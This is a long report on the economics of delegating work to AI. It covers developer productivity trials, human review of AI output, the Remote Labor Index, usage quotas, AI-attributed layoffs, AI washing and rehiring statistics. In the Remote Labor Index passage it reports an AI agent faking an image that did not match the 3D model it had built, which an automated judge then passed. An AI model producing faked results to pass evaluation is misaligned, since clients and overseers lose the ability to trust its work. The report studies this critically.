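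Braun also tries to link the gains directly to the change in investment, using the reform to predict how much each firm invested. But for the firms whose results improved, the reform barely predicts investment. The F-statistic, the usual measure of predictive strength, is only 0.19, and researchers normally want at least 10, so the resulting estimates are uninformative. The simpler comparison of profits is still a sign of waste, though it leaves out any losses to displaced workers.

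South Koreans still disagree about the credit. A 2025 opinion piece in The Korea Times urged the government to restore a 10% investment tax credit to encourage firms to adopt AI. If Braun's results hold, a larger credit would help young firms invest when they are short of cash, but would also pay for some poor projects at established firms. Limiting the credit to young firms would avoid some of that waste.

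### From equipment to AI

The US data end in the early 2010s and the Korean data in 2021, before firms began to use today's AI systems. An AI that processes insurance claims is more like the office computers that Tuzel and Zhang studied than like a paper mill's machinery, so their finding that routine jobs decreased is the more relevant one. Their finding that skilled jobs increased is a less reliable guide, because AI can also do some of the work of managers and engineers.

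The scale effect may be weaker too. A factory that cuts its costs can sell more goods, and then needs more people to make them. When an insurer cuts the cost of handling claims, its customers do not have more accidents. The insurer could use the savings to lower premiums and win customers, but some would come from rivals, who would then need fewer claims handlers.

Estimates that average over all equipment also cannot test policies that treat AI differently from other machines. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, for instance, proposes combining a tax on AI with subsidies for traditional capital and manual labour. To test such a policy, economists would need a tax change that affected some AI users more than others, and records of which tasks those firms gave to AI. The permanent return of full bonus depreciation in 2025 is poorly suited to this test, because firms that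 rent AI could already deduct their fees in full.

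## Experiments on relying on AI and checking its work

A firm that hands work to an AI has to judge whether the system is good enough, and it usually relies on someone to notice the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do both, often by hiring professionals for tasks similar to their normal work.

People over-rely on AI when they accept its wrong output, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test should measure both. If a test measured only over-reliance, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score but be no use to the firm.

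### Expected and measured gains

In early 2025, experienced software developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw determined whether they could use AI.

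The developers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. An employer who relied on the developers' estimates would have kept paying for a tool that slowed them down.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgment. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that they equally support saying that developers spent 24% more hours when using AI, because the answer depends on how one averages over short and long tasks. One method suited to small samples gives a range of plausible effects from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which just includes no effect. Even at the favourable end of that range, the developers saved far less time than the 20% they thought they had.

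The slowdown is also specific to its time and setting. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, on code they already knew well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had found that AI shortened the time 96 Google engineers spent on a complex task set by the researchers.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (plausible range 15% less to 9% more).

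METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. It considers its figures very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become, but thinks AI probably helped them more in early 2026 than a year before. A firm that wants to compare work done with and without AI should do so early, because staff who have come to depend on AI may also refuse to be in the comparison group.

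However, people seem partly able to tell where AI will help, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced completion time by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. The problems with the data also affect this estimate.

For 2026, there are more opinions than measurements. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that their work with AI was 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI in March 2025, and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. METR's early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

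### Recruiters with a better AI

In the models of oversight described earlier, reviewers check less carefully as AI improves. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. He paid them their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided which applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics.

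One group of recruiters received advice from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, a second from one that was right about 75% of the time, and a third from one that was always right. A fourth group had no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was and practiced with it on eight cases. The main results come from the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

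Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application whether they worked alone or with the 85% system, and ten seconds longer with the 75% system. Recruiters followed the better system's advice in about 74% of cases and the weaker system's in about 53%.

The effect on the recruiters' decisions is much less clear. They were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance. They did better with the weaker AI only on a second measure, which also counts how confident they were, and that result is borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He also notes that the instructions contained warmer praise for the better AI, so the recruiters may have responded to the praise rather than the accuracy figure.

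Collins draws a different lesson from the experiment, that on balance the recruiters relied too little on good advice. The better AI would have been right in 85% of cases on its own. With recruiters making the final decision, accuracy fell to about 74%, so they must have overruled at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100 applications. Even the recruiters with the perfect system were right only about 85% of the time. An employer that wanted accurate decisions on this task should therefore have delegated it to the AI.

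The recruiters had little chance to do better, because they were guessing a test score from a short CV. They could not have confirmed whether a recommendation was right, however careful they were.

### Work that a reviewer can check

Reviewers do better when they can compare the AI's answer with evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on debt cases where the debtor has not responded. Before ruling for the company claiming the debt, the court must confirm, among other things, that the claim is recent enough and that documents support the amount.

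Their AI assistant recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. Software searches the case file for every quotation and discards any that it cannot find. The researchers trained 66 law students in the court's procedure and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26% faster.

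| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters, better AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% |
| Recruiters, weaker AI | 72.3% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Court, date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Court, amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Court, debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Court, request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

In every row the AI did better than an unaided person. The recruiters lost most of the better system's advantage, while the students usually kept all of their AI's advantage and added a little. That small gain could be chance, but the students didn't generally make the results worse, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find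 it. For example, checking a quoted payment date takes a moment, but finding it can mean reading 55 pages.

The trial also gives a sense of unaided review in practice. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, while the court's own staff spend about four minutes. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. A firm that compares an AI with a careful, unhurried reviewer may be holding it to a higher standard than its own staff meet.

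Quotations help only if someone reads them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took the mere presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Similarly, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In an experiment cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong.

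Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer from the reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 questions on which an AI had little confidence, 76 of which it answered wrong. People who saw the AI's leading answers did much better on the questions it had got right but no better on the rest, where they adopted its wrong answer more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer. The method takes more of people's time, so a firm would probably keep it for the cases where its AI is least confident, which are also the cases where an independent opinion is most useful.

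Under-reliance on AI can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. They failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have fixed their mistake, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. An insurer that adds a second AI as a safeguard could therefore make matters worse when that AI shares the reviewer's mistake.

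Teams that did well on the quiz did not reliably use AI well. One strong team relied on it too little and one weak team too much, while middling teams struck the best balance. If the same is true of claims handlers, the best handlers will not necessarily make the best reviewers, so the insurer would have to test them at reviewing.

### Whole jobs

Most of these experiments concern a single answer or decision, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as designing a ring or producing an animated advertisement. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test contains 240 projects from 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as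 good.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

A rough calculation shows how this affects when firms should automate. The projects were worth about $583 on average. Suppose a firm has an AI try every project first and hires a professional whenever the AI's work is not good enough, and that each attempt costs $150, the Center for AI Safety's usual limit per attempt for Fable 5.

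| Best agent | Success rate | Average saving in fees | After paying for the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 | −$135 |
| Mid-2026 | 15.8% | $92 | −$58 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $241 | +$91 |

The same handover would have been premature in the summer but worthwhile by the end of the year. However, the calculation assumes that somebody spots every failure. The $91 has to pay for that checking, and it covers about four hours at the projects' average rate of $23 an hour. In this example, delegating without the check would still be premature even though automation saves money at this success rate, because almost six in ten clients would receive work below a professional's standard.

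The index gives firms no simple rule for choosing which projects to check, such as checking only the long ones, because AI agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Results on one set of jobs may also not apply to another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

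AI could not do the checking either, at least in mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human judges about older models, but it was far too generous to newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match the 3D model it had made. A judge had to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, which AI agents were still bad at. A firm that tested such a judge once and then upgraded its AI would have overestimated the improvement.

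Even a much higher success rate would not settle whether a firm can drop human review. One requirement in the Los Angeles trial was proof that the company now claiming a debt owned it. Only six of the 204 cases that students reviewed with the assistant failed this requirement. The students judged it correctly 93% of the time but found only three of the six failures. Someone who approved every case without reading it would have been right 97% of the time and found none of the failures.

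As in the claims office, review has to save more than it costs, counting any correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review by Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not, even though their AI was wrong in 15% of cases. In the court trial, review may well have saved more than it cost, even though the AI was wrong in only 6% to 13% of cases, because reviewers could look up the answer and a wrongful judgment can cost a debtor part of their wages.

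### Targets for using AI

Some firms try to speed up adoption by telling employees how much to use AI. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulations, but only 14.8% of the employees had tried it after a month.

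The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant. But among those who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. About 31% of queries copied an earlier query word for word or had nothing to do with work. Daily use more than doubled as the deadline approached.

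In July, headquarters halved the target in a memo that branches interpreted differently. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and fifteen kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced queries by about 29 per employee, but 26 of these were repeated or off-task, and useful queries hardly changed.

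Sales rose by 7% among salespeople whose target fell. They may have had more time for customers or used the assistant better, but the data cannot show which explains the increase. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sales figures cover just over 500 people in eight branches, though the result held up in several statistical checks.

The first target probably did some good, since many employees who had ignored the assistant tried it. But every branch had a target, so the study cannot show how many would have tried it anyway. The study gives better evidence that usage counts can mislead. A manager who looked only at the number of queries would have thought the company's work depended on AI far more than it did, and might have cut staff or delegated decisions to AI as a result. Headquarters changed the target because branches complained that 200 queries took too long. The platform had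 stored the full text of every query, but headquarters did not look at any of it before making the change.

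## Surveys and company data on AI-related job cuts

Some firms have cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. How many have done so is hard to establish because surveys from the same few months differ widely.

### Cuts made before AI delivers

*Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives worldwide. Work Forward's newsletter article *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the main results. In anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate headcount cuts, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

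Large cuts based on expectations were about ten times as common as large cuts based on results (21% compared with 2%). The 60% figure isn't comparable with the 2% because it includes anticipatory cuts of any size.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

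If both surveys described the same population, at least half of all firms would have cut jobs in anticipation of AI without counting this as an effect of AI. Some executives may not count such cuts, since a system that is not yet running has arguably had no effect. But the samples probably also differ. Yotzov and colleagues tried to match the mix of firms in each economy, where most firms are small. Their survey teams in the US and the UK recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them. They warn that paid online surveys aimed at groups such as senior executives can attract many impostors, up to 80% of respondents according to one study. Their figures are the better guide to the share of all firms that have cut jobs.

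On average, the same executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. They therefore expected to use roughly half of the productivity gain to produce more and the other half to employ fewer people.

The share of firms cutting jobs can differ greatly from the share of jobs lost, because a few large companies employ a large share of workers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives in the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces in 2026, while small ones expected modest growth. When the responses were weighted to represent the whole economy, the expected loss was less than 0.4% of jobs.

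This survey also shows how a firm could cut too many jobs in good faith. Executives believed AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. But the changes in revenue and headcount they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4% in most other industries. A firm with 1,000 employees that trusted the first figure would think it could manage with 18 fewer people, while the other two figures would justify cutting only eight or four jobs. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real productivity improvements. If so, the 18 cuts would be premature but eventually justified.

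Gartner (2026), a business and technology advisory company, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their firms had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using AI agents or similar tools. About 80% reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same at firms with high returns on the technology as at firms with modest or negative returns.

If firms had waited for automation to work before cutting jobs, cuts should have been more common where returns were high. The result suggests that many firms decided on cuts for other reasons. It does not show that cuts fail to save money, because a firm that cut 1% of its staff counts the same as one that cut 20%. Companies of this size also often reduce staff somewhere for reasons unrelated to AI. Gartner, which advises clients on skills and job redesign, concludes that firms should invest more in both.

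### Cuts that employers blame on AI

These surveys mostly describe 2025. The most widely quoted figures for 2026 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Hong's Fortune article *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts from January to October 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, employers cited AI for another 20,992 cuts in November, bringing the total for the year to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts.

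The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies greatly from month to month. The Executive Brief's *AI now drives 40% of layoffs as 2026 cuts surge past 2025* (2026) reports 87,714 such cuts by the end of May. AI accounted for 40% of May's 97,006 total cuts, or about 39,000, more than the next five months together. October had only about 1,300. A few big announcements can cause such swings, so one month's figure is a poor guide to the trend.

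Meanwhile, cuts for other reasons fell sharply. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in total from January to November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the decrease came from government. AI's share of cuts has therefore risen partly because the total fell. Since Challenger began tracking AI separately in 2023, employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to it, or just over one for every thousand US jobs.

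Challenger counts planned job cuts, some of which will take years. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The count also misses firms that quietly stop replacing people who leave. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 29% of executives said they were hiring fewer people in anticipation of AI.

Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI as a reason for job cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total on record, and 13,921 for the year through November, more than double the total for the same period in 2025.

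### AI washing

An employer that cites AI for job cuts may mean that AI already does the work, that it expects AI to do the work, or that it needs the money for AI. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, reports that this year's AI-related cuts include positions that companies eliminated to help pay for the technology. AI has not necessarily taken over any of the work those positions involved.

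The reason a firm gives for job cuts may also be false. AI washing means overstating a firm's use of AI, or blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Work Forward quotes the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong, who argues that blaming AI sounds better than admitting to a squeeze on profit margins and is politically safer than blaming tariffs. Other employers may hide AI's role to avoid a backlash from staff or customers. Challenger's count could therefore be too high or too low.

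The Israel Innovation Authority's *High Tech Employment Survey* (2026) found that, among Israeli technology companies planning layoffs, the share reporting that AI had substantially influenced their plans rose from 29% in December 2025 to 50% in June 2026. Yet the average layoff rate in the first half of 2026 was 2.8%, similar to that at the end of 2025. Firms may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or cuts caused by AI may have increased while other cuts declined. Over the same six months, the share of companies recruiting because of AI rose from 3% to 10%.

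Payroll records don't depend on the reasons companies give for job cuts, but researchers still have to work out what caused a change in employment. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of US payrolls by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which estimates that AI reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. According to Work Forward, the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet object that half of the apparent losses had occurred by June 2023, and they doubt that firms across the economy could have installed AI and reorganised their work within about six months of ChatGPT's launch. A Danish study found almost no effect of AI on jobs or earnings as of 2024.

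Their objection is strong if firms would have stopped hiring only once AI was doing the work. It is weaker if they stopped because they expected AI to do it, since a manager can leave a junior post vacant before adopting any AI. Even then, many firms would have had to form the same expectation very quickly.

More specific layoff announcements would make AI washing easier to detect. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast want layoff plans to name the work that AI changes. For example, staff and investors can check an insurer's statement that AI now settles claims for broken windscreens, but they can do little to check a statement that AI has made the company more efficient.

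### How often firms rehire

If firms cut jobs too early, some should later want the workers back. Several widely quoted figures that seem to measure this describe different groups.

| Figure | Share of whom | Source | What the source sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% had to reinstate the same or similar roles | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI | Robert Half | Recruitment |
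| 19.1% had lost their job to AI and been asked back | All US respondents, who were employed adults | SHL | Tests for assessing staff |
| 55% regret the cuts | Employers that cut jobs for AI | Forrester | Research and advice |
| 30% will need rehiring by 2029 (a forecast) | Employees who lost their jobs to AI | Gartner | Research and advice |

The 32% figure comes from a midyear survey by the recruitment company Robert Half, which polled more than 2,000 US hiring managers in April 2026, according to CFO Brew's *Two-thirds of employers to increase hiring in H2* (2026). The figure applies only to managers whose organisations had already cut positions because of AI. If three in ten organisations had done so, for example, about one in ten of all organisations would have reinstated a role.

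A reinstated role does not always mean the cut was a mistake. Hong reports that 40% of the managers who had reinstated roles said the work needed institutional knowledge that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than they had expected. But 39% mentioned increased business demand. A firm can automate successfully, win more customers and need more people, as many of the US factories that bought machines did. The share of managers reporting reinstatements also doesn't show how many roles came back, since a company that cut 200 positions and restored two could answer yes.

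Robert Half earns money when firms hire, so it benefits if employers believe that cutting staff for AI was a mistake. The 32% may still be accurate, but independent researchers should repeat the survey before anyone treats the figure as a failure rate.

The 55% figure for regret is weaker evidence. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) attributes it to the research company Forrester. It only makes sense as a share of employers that made AI-related job cuts, since fewer than 10% of firms in the representative survey reported any effect of AI on employment. "Regret" is also vague, because an employer may regret cutting the jobs at all, cutting too many, choosing the wrong people or handling the dismissals badly. Without the survey's sample and exact question, we can infer little from the figure about how often AI failed to do the work.

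Forrester expects firms to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower wages, while Gartner expects rehiring to cost more. If Forrester is right, a firm could give up on automation and still reduce its wage bill, so a reversal would not necessarily mean the firm had lost money.

### Why SHL's figure cannot be right

SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that SHL commissioned an online survey of 1,029 employed adults in the US and 1,007 in the UK in June and July 2026. In the survey, 19.1% of US respondents and 13% of UK respondents said that they had lost their job to AI and that the same employer had later asked them to return.

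SHL's 19.1% figure is a share of all the Americans in its survey, including those whose jobs AI had not affected. The headline of Hong's article incorrectly describes it as nearly 20% of US workers *replaced by AI* being asked back.

About 160 million people work in the US, so SHL's result would mean that roughly 30 million of them had lost a job to AI and been invited back. The total who lost jobs to AI would be even higher, because employers would not ask everyone back. Yet Challenger has counted only 214,218 announced job cuts that US employers blamed on AI since 2023. Its count misses many layoffs, but it would have to miss more than 99% of those caused by AI for both figures to be right.

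The representative survey of executives leads to the same conclusion. Fewer than one firm in ten reported any effect of AI on employment. If these were mostly large firms that together employed a quarter of all workers, they would have had to dismiss and then invite back about three quarters of their staff to produce SHL's figure. The executives answered about six months before SHL's respondents, but no data suggest that tens of millions of people lost their jobs in between. According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), US unemployment was 4% in November.

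Careless answers could explain much of the gap, because even a modest share of them can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of a rare event. If three in ten people chose yes or no at random, 15% of the sample would say yes even if the event had happened to nobody. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question and counted a reorganisation in which software took over some of their tasks. The reported margin of error of five percentage points allows only for chance in who was sampled, so it covers neither problem.

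The same doubt affects SHL's finding that 51% of the workers asked back would want a substantial pay rise. It covers only about 330 people in the two countries, and many of them may never have lost a job to AI. SHL also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells tests that firms can use to assess employees before deciding which jobs to automate.

Some well-documented cases show that companies do rehire, but Bussewitz's assessment that it is hard to know how often is more accurate than any of these percentages.

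### Share prices and borrowing costs

Share prices might help to identify which cuts were mistakes, if investors could tell. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026) reports that the broadcaster CNBC counted 23 large US companies that had linked layoffs to AI. On May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day they announced the cuts, by an average of about 25%.

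This is weak evidence that the layoffs hurt the companies. A coin tossed 23 times will land heads at least 13 times in about a third of attempts. The 25% average had to be negative because it leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall. The companies also announced their cuts on different dates, and some faced higher tariffs or fuel costs afterwards. CNBC had no control group of similar companies that kept their staff. A struggling company is more likely both to cut jobs and to lose market value, even if the cuts help.

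*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) summarises research by Ma and colleagues on hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. They measured how share prices reacted to the layoff announcements, which leaves less time for other events to affect the result. The average reaction was close to zero, although shares in some companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped.

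An average share-price reaction near zero has several possible explanations. Investors may have expected the cuts already, or they may have thought that the savings would roughly equal the damage. Daniel Keum, a management professor quoted by Market Briefs, suggests that if every company uses AI to cut costs, none gains an advantage over its rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes similar competition. The average is some evidence against the idea that managers can reliably raise the share price by blaming layoffs on AI. It does not measure the losses of dismissed workers, which shareholders do not bear.

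Two studies from China examine the other kind of AI washing, in which firms exaggerate their use of AI. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, scored listed companies on how much they promoted AI in their reports and presentations. Companies that promoted AI more did not later invest more in it. High-scoring companies' shares did unusually well in the three to six months after disclosure and unusually badly between six and twelve months, so a manager who planned to sell shares within a few months could still have profited from the exaggeration. Investors with long horizons, who often visited companies in person, were better at spotting such exaggeration.

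Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied borrowing costs from 2015 to 2024. They treated a company as overstating AI if it wrote much more about AI than its AI patents justified. Before 2021, such companies borrowed more cheaply than others. That year, China's government made AI a national priority in its five-year plan, which gave lenders a reason to examine companies' claims more closely. Afterwards, the borrowing costs of companies that overstated AI rose by 12.5 basis points relative to the rest, or $125,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

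The increase removed most of these companies' undeserved advantage, but they still did not pay more than honest ones. It is also small compared with the savings a large firm might claim from cutting staff. Patents are an imperfect test because an insurer that rents an AI system and describes it truthfully may have none. Xu and colleagues support their measure by showing that companies with high scores were more likely to break regulations later. Both Chinese studies suggest that investors and lenders can eventually penalise false claims about AI, but neither measures whether companies dismissed people too early.

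### Layoffs, morale and productivity

Ma argues that layoffs can also prevent companies from benefiting from AI. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. Fear of job loss was the most critical theme. After a company announced AI-related layoffs, its employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative.

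The researchers also found that firms whose employees viewed AI more favourably were more productive. Managers' optimism about AI, measured from about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors, was not significantly related to productivity. Ma concludes that AI layoffs are self-defeating because employees who fear for their jobs resist the tools meant to make them more efficient.

Low morale could plausibly reduce productivity. In the model by Gans and Landry, workers who expect to lose their jobs have less reason to help train an AI system, and Meta's employees did resist such a program. But the link between morale and productivity is a correlation. Successful firms can afford better tools, training and job security, which could make their employees more positive about AI. People who write reviews may also be unhappier than their colleagues. The sharp change in morale after layoff announcements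 is better evidence, but only of an effect on morale, not on output.

Researchers could test the whole argument by comparing offices of the same company that all adopted the same AI but did not all have layoffs. If output per person rose more slowly in the offices with layoffs, after adjusting for the kind of work each office did, Ma's explanation would be much more convincing.

### Mistaken cuts and early cuts

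A firm can be right to cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Suppose a claims handler resigns in January and the insurer expects AI to be able to do the job a year later. Recruiting and training a replacement would cost $20,000. Leaving the post empty for a year would cost a net $15,000, because overtime and delays would exceed the saved wages by that amount. The insurer is better off not hiring, and it can still recruit someone if the AI is late. Slower hiring is therefore easier to defend than dismissing experienced people, whose knowledge the firm may be unable to recover.

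A dismissal that the firm later reverses may still have been a reasonable risk. Suppose that dismissing a team now rather than in a year gains the insurer $100,000 if the AI is ready on time and loses it $150,000 if not. If the chance of success is 70%, the expected gain is $25,000, even though three in ten such decisions will go wrong. Similarly, if 32% of cuts failed, cutting early would still pay on average as long as a failure cost less than about 2.1 times what a success gained. Judging whether firms cut too early therefore requires estimates of the gain from a success and the loss from a failure, not just the percentage of firms that rehire.

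The pace of AI progress makes this harder to judge. In the earlier calculation based on the Remote Labor Index, giving freelance projects to AI lost money in mid-2026 but saved money by November. A firm that laid off people doing similar work in December 2025 would have cut too early, unless acting sooner brought another benefit, such as avoiding the cost of hiring people for a few months.

A firm's knowledge at the time it cut jobs is more informative than whether it later rehired. An insurer with a sound case for cutting early could name the tasks that AI would take over, give the AI's error rate on the insurer's own claims and say when it expected that rate to be low enough. It would also have kept enough experienced staff to handle the work if the system was late. In *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, Hoque, Davenport and Scade recommend starting by breaking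 jobs into tasks and finding out where AI improves performance, instead of starting with a headcount target.

Many firms appear to set a savings target first and then look for jobs to cut. SmarterArticles reports that, according to the Gartner analyst Tori Paulman, more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had received a savings target to meet through AI. A manager with such a target has to find jobs to cut whether or not the AI system is ready to do them. Some of those cuts may work out well, particularly if AI keeps improving quickly, but the manager would have had no good reason to expect that.

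After cutting jobs, the insurer can compare its full cost per claim, including rework, lost customers and rehiring, with the cost at a similar office that kept its staff. It should also check which work it gave back to people. If the number of claims has grown, rehiring may be a sign of success. If the AI handles easy claims well and the insurer has rehired people only for the hard ones, automation was worthwhile but went too far. If the insurer has had to restore the same jobs for the same number of claims because the AI made too many errors, it dismissed people too soon.

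## Cases in which firms reversed automation

A rollback is when a firm gives work or decisions back to people after handing them to a machine. The best-known recent examples are at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Klarna and Ford, all of which still use AI for much of that work. Older cases at General Motors, Tesla and Zillow help to separate faults in the machines from mistakes by the managers who bought them.

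### Two customer-service operations

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls its staff had to answer. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes the bank as saying that AI was making help easier and faster to get, partly by automating simple queries. In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it should have assessed the roles more thoroughly and that they had never been redundant.

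Calls to the bank had been rising. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, and that managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. The union forced the bank to address the problem by taking it to Australia's workplace tribunal after the bank refused to share its call figures.

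The bank's case for making 45 people redundant looks weak even on its own numbers. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the bank's claim that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. Forty-five people working 37.5 hours a week supply about 1,690 hours, so the bot could have replaced all of them only if each avoided call took about 50 minutes of staff time. Simple queries are usually short, and if they took six minutes each, the bot saved 200 hours a week. That is the work of five or six people who are always on the phone, or about eleven who spend half their time on other tasks.

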